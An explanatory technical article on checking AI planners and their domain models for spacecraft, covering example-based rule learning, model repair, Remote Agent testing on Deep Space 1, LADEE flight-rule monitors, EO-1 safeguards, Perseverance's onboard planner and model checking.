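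Prasad and colleagues tried this on 50 paid online participants, who were not required to know LTL. The participants only judged examples, and over three problems they reached the correct formula 56 percent of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL had managed 43 and 44 percent on the same problems. The comparison favors PICK, because its candidates always included the correct formula, while the trained people had to write their own.

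The tool also helped when every candidate was wrong. One such problem was to find a pattern that accepts valid calendar dates. Of the participants who chose from a list, 26 percent correctly answered that none of the candidates worked. Of those who judged examples, 70 percent gave that answer if they could also see the candidates and 66 percent if they could not. On a set of rules about who may read and edit a company's documents, judging examples raised accuracy from 40 percent to 66 and 70 percent.

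PICK chooses its examples mainly to show where the candidates differ. If every candidate for a flight rule omits the same exception, PICK is unlikely to choose an example to test that exception. The examples also have to be short enough to judge at a glance. A reviewer can easily judge a few states of three coloured lights, but for a three-month spacecraft plan, a modeller would first have to extract the few activities that matter.

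### Repairing a model from labelled plans

An expert's verdicts on example plans can also help correct the domain model. Sheng and Bercher, citing a 2025 survey by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, call this model repair. Lin and colleagues' program searches for the smallest repair that fits the verdicts. They tested it partly on models with handmade flaws inspired by practical applications.

The rover model with a missing delete effect is small enough to repair by hand. Driving requires "arm stowed", but unstowing the arm does not delete that fact. The expert labels two plans:

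- **Good:** unstow, sample, stow, drive.
- **Bad:** unstow, sample, drive, which should fail at "drive".

In the flawed model, the state before the bad drive is "at A, arm stowed, arm out, rock sampled". The drive will fail there only if an earlier action deletes something that driving requires, or if driving gains a new precondition that is false in this state. There are six single changes to try, excluding those that would make driving impossible altogether.

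| Change | Bad plan | Good plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unstow deletes "arm stowed" | Fails at drive | Works |
| Sample deletes "arm stowed" | Fails at drive | Works |
| Drive requires the arm not to be out | Fails at drive | Works |
| Unstow deletes "at A" | Fails too early, at sample | Fails |
| Sample deletes "at A" | Fails at drive | Fails |
| Drive requires the rock to be unsampled | Fails at drive | Fails |

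The first three changes agree with both labels. Each is a single edit, so we can't choose between them by size. The second is wrong because it would let a rover unstow its arm, skip the sampling and still drive. If the expert also labels "unstow, drive" as bad, with the failure at "drive", that label rules out the second change.

With either of the two remaining changes, a rover whose arm is out has to stow it before driving. The changes differ when the rover tries to unstow its arm twice in a row. The second attempt fails if unstowing deletes "arm stowed", but it is possible if the modeller instead adds the new condition to driving, because "arm stowed" then stays true after the first attempt.

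So the final choice depends on how the expert labels "unstow, unstow". If a repeated command causes an error on the real rover, the plan is bad, and only the correct repair is left. But if the hardware ignores the repeat, an engineer could reasonably label the plan good. That label rules out the correct repair and leaves the one in which the arm is both stowed and out. Driving would be safe, but if the modeller later added a reversing action that required only "arm stowed", the rover could reverse with its arm extended. The modeller should therefore show the expert the proposed change as well as the plans, and ask whether unstowing the arm really leaves it stowed.

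## Testing plans against reviewed requirements: the Remote Agent

In May 1999, a planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe produced plans that the spacecraft carried out without anyone on Earth approving them first. The planner was part of the Remote Agent, the first artificial intelligence system to control a NASA spacecraft. Its team tested plans against English-language requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed, and published the resources the tests took, what they found and some of what they missed.

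### The planner and its model

The Remote Agent had three main programs, according to Bernard, Gamble and colleagues in *Remote Agent Experiment*. The planner made plans, an executive turned them into commands, and a diagnosis program worked out the hardware's state from sensor readings. Controllers on the ground sent goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. At the start of the experiment and after any serious failure, the spacecraft waited in a safe idle state while the planner worked.

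The domain model used timelines and tokens. It covered only the probe's cruise, in which the engine thrust for long periods, with breaks for communication and for navigation pictures of asteroids. One rule required the spacecraft to point in a constant direction and the engine to get 2,416 watts during thrusting. It also required the engine to be in standby immediately before and after. The model had 48 such rules, most with several clauses, and a typical plan had 50 to 80 tokens.

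The planner could return an incorrect plan or find none within its time limit, which Smith and colleagues call a convergence failure.

### From a requirement to a verdict

The test for incorrect plans had five steps:

1. The planning team wrote a small set of requirements in first-order logic, which can express statements such as "for every picture in the plan, there is a turn before it".
2. Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of the requirements for accuracy and completeness.
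3. Testers ran the planner on a few hundred combinations of goals, starting states and settings.
4. A test oracle, a program that decides whether a result is right or wrong, loaded each plan into a database and tested the requirements as queries. A much simpler oracle checked whether the planner had finished in time.
5. A tester looked into the failures, grouped those that seemed to have the same cause and filed bug reports.

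*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that subsystem engineers also reviewed the execution traces of the normal scenarios. A trace records what the Remote Agent did during a test run, so an engineer reading one could notice a problem that none of the written requirements covered.

### Two checks in one program

In *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, Feather and Smith describe the program that checked the plans. It ran two kinds of query, which are easy to confuse because both list rules that a plan has passed.

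| | Translated constraints | Reviewed requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The domain model | The planning team, with engineers reviewing the English |
| Number | Over 200, counting each clause | A small set |
| Who writes the query | A program | A person |
| Likely cause of a failure | A bug in the planner | An error in the model |
| What a pass leaves open | Whether the model is right | Whether the requirements are complete |

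Checking plans against the translated constraints can show where the planner breaks the model's rules, but the reviewed requirements are needed to find rules that are wrong or missing in the model. If a modeller forgot to forbid taking pictures while the engine is thrusting, for example, only a reviewed requirement could catch the omission.

Feather and Smith write that they checked thousands of test cases for "adherence to hundreds of flight rules". Those rules appear to be the constraints translated from the planner's model, since the handwritten set was small. If so, the checks are good evidence that the planner obeyed its model, but no evidence that the model contained the right rules.

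### The thrust and idle example

Every constraint in the model had the same form: if token A exists in the plan, then some token B exists in relation R to it. In logic, this is

$$\forall x\,\bigl(A(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(B(y) \wedge R(x,y))\bigr).$$

One of these constraints concerns the ion engine's schedule, which consists of thrust segments and idle segments. An idle segment has to have a thrust segment directly before it and another directly after it, with no gaps. The program split this into two queries:

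$$\forall x\,\bigl(\textit{idle}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\textit{thrust}(y) \wedge y \text{ meets } x)\bigr)$$

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\textit{idle}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\textit{thrust}(y) \wedge x \text{ meets } y)\bigr)$$

Suppose a plan has the engine thrust from hour 0 to hour 10, idle until hour 14 and thrust again until hour 30. It passes both queries. If the idle segment starts at hour 11 instead, no thrust segment ends then, so the plan fails the first query but still passes the second. Because the queries are separate, the tester can see that the gap is before the idle segment, not after it.

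Feather and Smith's printed version of the second query omits a variable. As written, the query requires a thrust segment somewhere in the plan and some activity directly after the idle segment, but it does not require that activity to be the thrust segment. Feather and Smith tidied the query for publication, so the working program may not have had this error.

### Vacuous, justified and deferred passes

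A plan can pass the idle rule in several ways, and the program reported them separately. Suppose each of these plans covers 48 hours, and the engine's schedule is as follows:

| Engine schedule | Result for the idle rule |
|---|---|
| Thrust 0–10, idle 10–14, thrust 14–48 | Pass, with the two thrust segments as justification |
| Thrust 0–48 | Vacuous pass |
| Thrust 0–40, idle 40–48 | Pass so far, with one check deferred |
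| Thrust 0–10, idle 11–14, thrust 14–48 | Fail |

The second plan passes vacuously because it has no idle segment. If every test plan were like this, a thousand passes would be no evidence that the planner handles idle segments properly. Feather and Smith's program therefore listed which constraints each plan had exercised. Handwritten requirements can also pass vacuously. For example, a ban on taking pictures during thrust is not really tested if no test plan includes both picture-taking and thrust.

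For an ordinary pass, the planning experts wanted more than "OK", so the program also listed, for each idle segment, the thrust segments that satisfied the rule. The planner recorded its own reasons for each activity, and the program checked that every constraint it found applied in a plan appeared among those reasons, and vice versa. This comparison helped Feather find errors that made the program too lenient, but it could not reveal a missing rule, because the constraints and the reasons came from the same model.

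In the third plan, a thrust segment may or may not follow the idle one, depending on the next plan. The program passed such a plan but listed the deferred check. Someone then has to apply that check to the next plan. Otherwise, two plans can each pass and still break the rule where they join.

In an early version of the planner, a few constraints had several alternatives, and which one applied depended on information that was not in the plan. The checking program tried each alternative, passed the plan if one of them held, and reported what the missing information would have to be. If the real information was different, the plan broke the constraint despite passing.

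### Building the checker

Feather, who built the program, was an expert in software verification but not in planning or spacecraft, and the planning experts had little time to teach him. So he started with a plan they had already approved. If his program reported many faults in it, he assumed he had misunderstood the modelling language. He then narrowed the problem to a specific question for the experts, such as which default applied to a time range.

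Misunderstandings that made the program accept bad plans were harder to spot because they produced no alarms. To find them, Feather deliberately put errors into genuine plans and ran the program on the altered plans.

The finished program took about two minutes per plan. When the modellers changed the constraints, it translated the whole set again, and Feather had to correct the result only once.

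### Writing down what a rule is for

The planner's language accepted only constraints of the form "if A, then some B", so modellers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several constraints meant to have the same effect together. The database language was less restrictive, so Smith could often write the original rule as a single query. NASA Tech Briefs (2001) describes this as expressing the intent of the constraints by hand.

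The ban on taking pictures during thrust shows why this is useful. The planner's language has no direct way to forbid a combination, so a modeller might require every picture-taking activity to fall within a period when the engine is in standby. The handwritten query checks that no picture overlaps a period of thrust. As with the rover's stowage rule, the query can reveal that the modeller left the standby condition off one of the activities.

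With the requirements in the oracle, the team could also test every new version of the planner's model without asking the engineers to review it again. Bernard and colleagues write that for about a year and a half, the team changed the model only to make the search more efficient. The engineers' knowledge of the spacecraft had not changed, but each rewrite could still have introduced an error.

Smith and colleagues call for methods to address the two weaknesses they concede, incomplete requirements and wrong English versions. Deliberately bad plans, like those Feather used, can help with the second. For example, the English version might forbid pictures during thrust, while the query detects only pictures that start during thrust. A test plan in which a picture starts one minute before the burn and continues into it would expose the mismatch.

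This doesn't work for a missing requirement, because nobody knows which bad plan to write. The team's division of work probably made missing requirements harder to notice. Each member specialised in the planner, the executive or the diagnosis program, so anyone who wanted to know how the Remote Agent handled the camera had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues recommend organising such teams by spacecraft subsystem and giving the experts tools to write the models themselves. This would remove one translation step, but somebody else would then have to review the requirements.

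Two of the team later worked on a planner for a CubeSat (a type of small satellite) that was already in orbit. In *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020) used an assurance case for the planner. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for use, and it can explicitly include the assumption that the requirements are complete, so that reviewers can challenge it.

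### Choosing the test cases

Smith and colleagues described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the camera's health and the duration of turns. They chose two to ten values for each. That still left about 30 billion combinations, so they used two methods to select a manageable number.

Single-value tests start from a normal case that is known to work and change one parameter at a time. If parameter $i$ has $v_i$ values, this takes

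$$1 + \sum_i (v_i - 1)$$

tests. When one of them fails, the tester knows which change caused the failure.

Pairwise tests cover every combination of values for any two parameters. A made-up example has three parameters with two values each: how long the engine takes to start, how long the spacecraft takes to turn towards an asteroid, and how soon the window for taking pictures opens. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs. In this example, the planner might have trouble when the start-up and the turn together take longer than the time left before the window opens.

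| Engine start-up | Turn | Time until window | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 25 minutes | Pass |
| 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 45 minutes | 35 minutes | Pass |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 45 minutes | 40 minutes | Pass |
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | Pass |

All four tests pass, but only one of the eight possible combinations fails. If the start-up takes 30 minutes and the turn takes 20, together they need 50 minutes, but the window opens in 45. Pairwise testing can miss failures like this, which depend on three values at once.

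Pairwise testing scales well because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Smith and colleagues needed 126 pairwise tests, 119 single-value tests and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces with other software. These add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues give the total as 289. They may have counted the 22 interface tests twice. Bernard and colleagues give a third figure, 269 planner tests for each software release.

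### Nearly six weeks per cycle

The team received a new version of the software every six to eight weeks and repeated the tests each time. Smith and colleagues break down the work for one cycle:

| Task | Work-weeks |
|---|---|
| Updating and debugging the test cases and tools | 3.0 |
| Running the tests and oracles | 0.1 |
| Reviewing the oracles' output | 1.5 |
| Filing bug reports | 0.5 |
| Confirming that bugs were fixed | 0.5 |
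| Total | 5.6 |

Running everything took half a working day of the testers' time. More than half of the effort went into updating the tests, mostly because the model, the goals and the file formats kept changing, sometimes without notice. An outdated test could give the planner the wrong input, and the planner might then fail a test it should have passed or pass one it should have failed.

Incorrect plans took only two to three days per cycle to investigate, because the tester had a plan to look at and the oracle identified the activities that broke the rule. Convergence failures, in which the planner produced no plan, took eight to ten days because the tester had to read a record of the planner's search or compare the failed case with a similar one that had worked.

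### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues sorted the bugs by type and by the tests that found them. The "other" column includes bugs found by the interface tests and bugs people came across during development.

| Type of bug | Single-value tests | Found only by pairwise tests | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
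| Engine (the planner's search program) | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

The two selection methods together found 74 of the 84 known correctness and convergence bugs, or 88 percent, but only about half of the other known bugs. Nobody knows how many correctness and convergence bugs went undetected. If any did, the methods found less than 88 percent of the total.

Pairwise tests found many additional convergence bugs but few additional correctness bugs. Smith and colleagues suggest that convergence failures often come from several constraints interacting. But if an activity lacks a condition, a single change that brings the activity into the plan may expose the error.

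The table does not separate the bugs exposed by the reviewed requirements from those exposed by the translated constraints, so we can't tell how many errors in the model the engineers' review helped to find. That number would matter most to another team considering this method.

Bernard and colleagues count 233 problem reports for the planner and attribute about 45 percent to the model and less than 10 percent to the engine. In the table above, engine bugs make up 30 percent, so the two papers must have classified problems differently. In both counts, testing found many problems outside the planner's search program.

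### What the tests missed

The made-up example of pairwise testing resembles a real bug, which depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation window and the time needed to turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. The pairwise tests missed the bug, and the team found it by chance while integrating the software. Smith and colleagues note that an equation relating the three times would have shown which values to test.

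Nayak and colleagues report 22 requests to change the planner in 1999, after the formal tests had ended. These were a little over 9 percent of all the planner's problem reports. In most cases, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in time. One cause was a wrong assumption about how long the spacecraft took to turn. The longest turn in the tests took 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. The oracles could not reveal this because they checked only the cases that the testers had chosen.

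Another cause was a late change of goals. The team had tested variations of a 12-hour scenario and a six-day one, but in March 1999 the mission's managers wanted much less thrusting and the camera left on. The team compressed the six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack between activities and made the search harder. Smith and colleagues say in one place that the new goals exposed no new bugs and in another that they caused new convergence failures. Nayak and colleagues agree with the second account.

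The team did not have time to repeat all the tests for the new scenario, so it concentrated on when the planner might have to replan after a failure. Replanning could start at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. The team used its knowledge of the model to identify 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and tested 88 starting times at, near or between them. These tests revealed two more bugs. The team estimated that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5 percent of starting times, or about 14 minutes in two days, and prepared a procedure in case this happened.

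By then, the team did not fix every bug it found, because each fix meant more testing. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes. Sometimes the team left the model unchanged and added a flight rule to keep the spacecraft out of the situation the model handled badly. The model was then safe to use only with that rule, and anyone who reused it for another mission would need to know this.

### Measuring coverage

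Coverage measures how much of a model the tests have exercised. Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure for planning models. They chose test values by intuition, or used a high, a middle and a low value when they had no strong intuition. They expected that this had left gaps, and proposed several ways to measure them.

The simplest coverage measure counts how many of the model's constraints the test plans exercise, and with which values. The program that Feather and Smith built already recorded part of this when it separated vacuous passes from the rest. However, this measure covers only constraints that are in the model. If the ban on pictures during thrust is missing from the model, the tests can reach 100 percent coverage without testing it. Coverage derived from the written rules, which a later section describes, does not have this weakness.

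Another proposal is to look for goals that compete with each other. If two types of goal both use power, the tests should include plans in which the first type alone demands too much power, plans in which the second type alone does, and plans in which only the two together do.

Smith and colleagues also estimated the work needed to test goals of every kind instead of variations on the expected ones. With up to three goals of each type, the model would need 140 parameters. If each parameter had five values, the team would need 337 pairwise tests or 1,700 single-value tests. At their rate of about ten tests a day, the pairwise tests would take seven weeks and the single-value tests 34 weeks. Many of the generated goals would also be impossible to achieve, so the testers would need a program to filter them out.

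### The flight

The two-day scenario began on 17 May 1999. The planner's search soon took a different path from the one in the ground rehearsal, which worried the team. The planner was solving a slightly different problem because its file of asteroid targets differed from the copy on the ground, but it still produced a correct plan.

The next morning, the ion engine was still running after the planned end of its burn. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other, a fault that had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. Controllers stopped the experiment after it had met about 70 percent of its objectives. The team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight, and the spacecraft ran it on 21 May. During that run, a message about the engine's state was lost, which left the Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine. This did no harm, and the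 experiment met the rest of its objectives.

Neither problem came from the domain model. The 18 May plan included the end of the burn, but the executive did not carry it out, and no check on the plan could have caught that.

The planner itself showed no faults in flight, which is encouraging but limited evidence that the model was right. It made only a few plans, all for scenarios close to those the team had tested, and an error in a part of the model that these plans did not use would have stayed hidden. A plan could also have broken a rule without any visible effect. Smith and colleagues credit the tests with giving the mission's managers enough confidence to approve the experiment, but add that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability".

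## Checking flight rules in mission operations: LADEE and later missions

From September 2013 to April 2014, NASA's Ames Research Center operated the LADEE probe around the Moon and sent it new commands daily. People or a planner wrote a high-level plan, and software called a command sequencer turned it into a sequence of commands. Before each upload, another program checked that sequence against the mission's flight rules. This checker didn't use a domain model, so it worked the same way whether people or a planner had written the plan.

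### What the checker read

A LADEE sequence had tens to hundreds of commands, each with a time, a name and a list of parameters. It had no loops or branches, so the order and timing of its commands were fixed before upload. Kurklu and Havelund could therefore use TraceContract, a library for analysing event logs, by treating the sequence as a log of commands not yet executed.

The checker had three inputs:

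- the command sequence
- the state that the operator expected the spacecraft to be in when the sequence began
- the rules to check, which the operator selected from a list grouped by subsystem

It ran the monitor for each selected rule and produced a report. A clean report therefore covered only the selected rules, and for some of them it also depended on the operator entering the right starting state.

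TraceContract offers the operators of LTL, but the LADEE monitors did not use them. Kurklu instead wrote small state machines in the programming language Scala. Each machine waits for a certain command and then moves to a new state, where it may wait for another. She could also add ordinary code, and one monitor calculates a mathematical function of a command's arguments and rejects the command if the result breaks a constraint. However, rules written as programs are hard for other programs to analyse, for instance to check whether two rules conflict.

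### Hot and cold states

A monitor that is waiting for a command can be in a hot state or a cold state. If the command hasn't come by the end of the sequence, a monitor in a hot state reports an error and one in a cold state does not. In *TraceContract*, Barringer and Havelund use hot states for things that must happen and cold states for things that must not.

Kurklu and Havelund illustrate this with a rule that a device must activate within 30 time units of getting power. They run the monitor on three commands:

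| Number | Command | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | power | 100 |
| 2 | transmit | 130 |
| 3 | activate | 150 |

The power command puts the monitor into a hot state that stores the time, 100. The monitor is not waiting for a transmit command, so the second command changes nothing. When the activate command arrives, the monitor tests whether 150 − 100 is less than 30. The difference is 50, so the monitor reports a violation.

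The report names the monitor and identifies command 3 as the violation. It also lists the power and activate commands that led to the violation, and leaves out the transmit command. In a sequence of several hundred commands, this saves the operator a lot of searching.

Other sequences show how the same monitor behaves:

| Sequence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| power 100, activate 120 | Pass | The gap is 20 |
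| power 100, transmit 130 | Fail | The hot state never ends |
| transmit 130 | Vacuous pass | No power command starts the wait |
| power 100, power 110, activate 135 | Fail | Each power command starts its own wait, and the first lasts 35 |

A second monitor in the same example requires each command to have a later time than the one before. After every command, it waits in a cold state for the next one. If this state were hot, every sequence would fail, because the last command has no successor. The activation monitor needs a hot state because otherwise a sequence could power a device, never activate it and still pass.

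Hot states cause problems where one sequence ends and the next begins. Suppose today's sequence powers on a device ten seconds before the sequence ends, and tomorrow's begins by activating the device. The monitor reports a missing activation in today's sequence. Tomorrow's sequence contains no power command, so the monitor does not check the time between the two commands. An operator who dismisses the report as a false alarm then has to check the timing by hand.

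### How a misspelt name silences a rule

LADEE's printed monitor against activating feature y during the disabling of feature x has the "dispable x" typo in one branch, although the flown version may not have had it. Suppose both commands have the time stamp 200 and disabling x takes ten seconds. The result then depends on which command comes first in the file:

| Order | Correct spelling | As printed |
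|---|---|---|
| disable x, activate y | Fail | Fail |
| activate y, disable x | Fail | Pass |

In the second case, the monitor detects the activation and waits in a cold state for a command called "dispable x". That command never comes, and because the state is cold, the report looks the same as for a safe sequence.

A similar mistake would be obvious in a hot state. If someone misspelt an activation command in LADEE's handwritten table of devices, the monitor would wait for a command that never came and report an error every time a sequence switched that device on. But if someone misspelt the device's name, the monitor would never start waiting, and would skip the device without reporting an error.

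Scala's compiler can't catch these mistakes because the command names are plain text. A short program could compare every name in the monitors with the spacecraft's list of commands. This would find "dispable x" but not a wrong name that is also a real command, such as "enable x". To find that, the team would need to test each branch with a sequence that breaks the rule in the way the branch is meant to detect.

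### Seven months of use

Kurklu programmed 37 flight rules, and the mission actively used 31 of them. She found it harder to match the rules' English terms to command parameters than to write the code. Nobody reported a bug in TraceContract itself.

Kurklu and Havelund asked the person who had been responsible for LADEE's command sequences how often the checker found errors, and were told "often, perhaps every other command sequencing cycle". The University of Manchester's *Rule-based analysis for talking to spacecraft*, a report on the effects of the university's research, states that the checker processed over 250 sequences and found safety issues in roughly half. It supports this with the same quotation, so "roughly half" probably comes from that person's recollection rather than a separate count.

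This is reasonable evidence that the checker was useful, since the operator saw its reports throughout the mission and remembered errors occurring regularly. But it doesn't show how serious the errors were. One of LADEE's monitors only gives warnings about fractions of a second, and some reports may have been false alarms. If the same mistake kept recurring, it would have been better to correct the sequencer or the plans.

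The recollection also can't show how many errors the checker missed. Some could have gone unnoticed even though LADEE completed its mission, because a sequence can break a rule without doing visible harm. To estimate how many it missed, the team could have put known errors into real sequences and counted how many the checker found, much as Feather altered the Remote Agent's plans to test his program.

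### Earth Observing-1: checks in layers

LADEE's operators could check every command because the sequence was final before upload. Operators cannot do this when the planner runs on the spacecraft. From January 2004, planning software on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite could detect events such as volcanic eruptions in the satellite's images and schedule more observations. A satellite in that kind of orbit typically has eight ten-minute contacts with the ground per day, so people could not approve each new plan.

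*Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes a system with three layers. The planner, CASPER, chose activities, and a second program, the executive, turned them into commands. The satellite's original flight software carried out the commands and could reject dangerous ones. Each layer checked what it received from the layer above.

To build the planner's and the executive's models of the spacecraft, the team studied past command sequences and the mission's operating procedures. One procedure limited an imaging instrument called Hyperion to 19 minutes of continuous use. The team also read the list of conditions that triggered the spacecraft's fault protection, because normal operations should not trigger any of them. Engineers and operators with three years' experience of the spacecraft then reviewed the models.

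In a separate safety review, experts on each subsystem looked at the commands the new software could send and listed the ways it could harm the spacecraft. Starting from hazards gave them a chance to notice a rule that was missing from the models. They then proposed safeguards, often several for the same hazard:

| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
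| Operations | Check that a turn-off command follows each turn-on command within the limit | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| Planner | Plan both commands together, within the limit | Plan turns only when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Turn the instrument off if it stays on too long | Refuse to turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Enter a safe mode if the covers are open and the instrument points near the Sun |

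The last two layers respond to what the spacecraft is actually doing, so they could still act if the plan contained a turn-off command but the instrument stayed on. A checker like LADEE's would have passed that plan because the commands were correct.

The team also gave CASPER old science requests and compared its commands with those human operators had sent for the same requests. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a constraint. This comparison can reveal unwritten rules that operators follow, but only for situations they have already handled.

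A program generated some of the executive's checks from CASPER's model, so those checks were less independent than the layered design suggests. Cichy and colleagues print an example for calibrating the Hyperion instrument. Their text and the comment in the model both say that the instrument's cover must be open, but the model itself and the generated check require it to be closed.

The code may be right and the English wrong. The satellite took a dark calibration image in October 2003, and a closed cover would make sense for that. The executive's check can't show which is right, because it takes the required position from the model and only confirms that the real cover is in that position.

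### A monitor written without the planner's model

The team could not test every situation. Even with only two values for each of 36 parameters, there would have been $2^{36}$ cases, or more than 68 billion, and each would have taken a few hours. So the testers started from a normal scenario, as the Remote Agent's testers had, and varied it. They drew many of the values at random, mostly from the range they considered acceptable, and added unexpected events such as faults. In the first six months, they ran more than six years of simulated operations.

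A simulator checked each run against the constraints in CASPER's model, so it could not test the model itself. The Remote Agent's translated constraints had the same limitation. The team also built a safety monitor "with no knowledge of the CASPER or SCL models" (SCL was the executive). The monitor read the commands sent to the spacecraft and used state machines to look for violations, as the LADEE checker did.

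Some made-up errors in the 19-minute limit show what the separate monitor adds:

| Error | Simulator using CASPER's model | Separate safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A planner bug leaves Hyperion on for 25 minutes | Finds it | Finds it |
| The model's limit is 29 minutes | Misses it | Finds it if a test run exceeds 19 minutes |
| The model's limit is 9 minutes | Misses it | Misses it |
| The procedure allows 19 minutes, but the ageing instrument overheats after 15 | Misses it | Misses it |

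The third error makes the planner too restrictive. It might reject useful observations, but it never sends a forbidden command, so a monitor that checks for forbidden commands won't detect this error. The fourth error is in the experts' rule. The safety monitor's constraints came from the same reviews as the model's, so the reviewers' mistakes and omissions could be in both.

Cichy and colleagues treated every violation the monitor found as a high-priority defect, but they don't report how many it found. The case for writing the monitor separately therefore rests more on the reasoning in the table than on measured results.

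### Perseverance: a schedule that changes after upload

On 5 October 2023, an onboard planner took control of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Until then, operators had sent the rover a master sequence with fixed times, which included generous margins because nobody could predict exactly how long each activity would take. They now send a plan file that lists activities with their priorities, allowed times and conditions, and the rover works out the schedule. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), the newest account, reports that the rover revises that schedule 16 times a day on average. By December 2025, it had carried out over 400 plans covering more than 700 Martian days.

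This changes what a check before upload can cover. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, explain that the team first considered simulating the many ways a plan could unfold, but settled on simulating only the most likely one and reacting to real problems. They argue that time windows, dependencies and limits on parallel activities leave the rover few real alternatives on a given day, and that its fault protection adds another layer of safety. The simulation runs the rover's flight software, as JPL's *Mars 2020 RSVP (Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform)* (2025) describes. R&D World reports that engineers also used a simulation of the rover to check two drives they had planned with a language model in December 2025.

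A single simulated run can miss an error that depends on the order of activities. Suppose a flight rule requires a calibration before a measurement, but the plan file omits this dependency. In the simulation, the calibration happens to come first, so the plan passes. On Mars, the instrument takes longer to warm up, so the planner postpones the calibration and the measurement goes first.

With plan files, the rover now enforces many of the constraints that ground checks enforced for master sequences. The team encodes these constraints in the plan file, so an encoding error directly affects what the rover does.

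People still had to check many flight rules themselves when Perseverance landed in February 2021. Hazelrig and colleagues report that about 60 of the roughly 800 rules had automated checks, and describe the checking as "heavily manual". They give no later figure. The JPL paper *Tower* describes software, first written for Perseverance and the older Curiosity rover, that can combine results from several rule checkers and from the simulation.

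### Testing Perseverance's planner

*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the tests of the planner's first version, in which testers covered 154 requirements with 32 groups of tests and resolved 57 anomalies. Programmers corrected the software for some anomalies, and the team chose workarounds for others, such as a new flight rule for the operators. The planner does not take account of rules added this way, so a person or a checker on the ground has to enforce them.

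In one test, activity B could run only if activity X had not been scheduled, and the plan contained no activity X. The condition is true in ordinary English, but the rover's software treats any condition on an unknown activity as false. A wrong activity number in a plan file can therefore stop an activity from running, which operators are likely to notice. They would probably not notice that a wrong name had stopped a check from running, as happened in LADEE's printed monitor.

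Chien (2025) explains in an earlier *Trusted AI on Mars* talk that the testers relied less on complete scenarios than the Earth Observing-1 team had. They mostly tested individual functions, but also converted hundreds of plans the rover had already carried out on Mars into the new format. These plans were more realistic than invented ones, though they came from operators who had worked with fixed times and wide margins.

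Before the handover, the planner controlled the rover in three trials on Mars. Waldram (2025) reports in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that the first trial lasted about half an hour and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The last covered a full Martian day of real work.

### How independent the ground checks are

Operators prepare each plan with a ground planner that, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), uses the same core algorithm as the onboard planner. This helps operators predict what the rover will do. But if both planners schedule a drive at ten o'clock, their agreement doesn't show that ten o'clock is a good time, because a flaw in the algorithm or in the shared constraints would affect both.

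The electrical power calculations do differ. Hazelrig and colleagues mention three power models that the team had not reconciled by March 2025. The ground model is cautious and often predicts less energy than the rover turns out to have. Operators get around this by marking some activities as optional. The ground model doesn't count these, and the rover protects its battery by checking onboard that it has enough energy before running them.

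Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. Far more of the 25 concerned problems that the team caught on the ground, some in simulation, than problems on the rover. None made the team go back to master sequences, though it did so for planned breaks such as a software update. One contributing cause of the anomalies was a mistake in how the ground model encoded which activities could run in parallel.

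Six of the reports involved failed activities. Waldram appears to attribute one and a half of these to the onboard software, one to a process on the ground and three and a half to flaws in the heating data. Staff prepare that data with new scripts and then review it by hand, a step Waldram calls "prone to operator error".

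## Searching the model itself for rule violations

A domain model may allow a plan that breaks a flight rule even if a thousand test plans all obey it. To rule this out, the team has to determine whether the model allows any plan that breaks the rule. Smith and colleagues judged this question almost certainly undecidable for the Remote Agent's model. For smaller or simplified models, a program can often answer it by search.

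### Two ways to search

In the rover model with the missing precondition, the rover is at A or B, its arm is stowed or out, and the rock is sampled or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. Here it starts with the rover at A and the arm stowed, tries every possible action there and in each resulting state, and records the states it has visited. After two steps it finds "unstow, drive", in which the rover starts driving with its arm out. This is a counterexample, a run that the model allows and the rule forbids.

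In the repaired model, the search visits all eight states and finds no drive that begins with the arm out, which proves that no such drive is possible from this starting state.

Large models are hard to search because each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. With 20 more facts, the rover could have over eight million states. Engineers call this growth state explosion. Most model checkers also can't read planning languages, so someone has to translate the model first, and the proof then applies to the translation.

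The alternative is to let the planner do the search, with a violation of the rule as its goal. For the rover, the modeller can add one line to the effects of driving:

```
:effect (and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to)
             (when (arm-out) (rule-broken)))
```

`when` applies an effect only if its condition held before the action. If the goal is `(rule-broken)`, a planner using the flawed model returns the plan "unstow, drive". With the repaired model, no plan reaches the goal.

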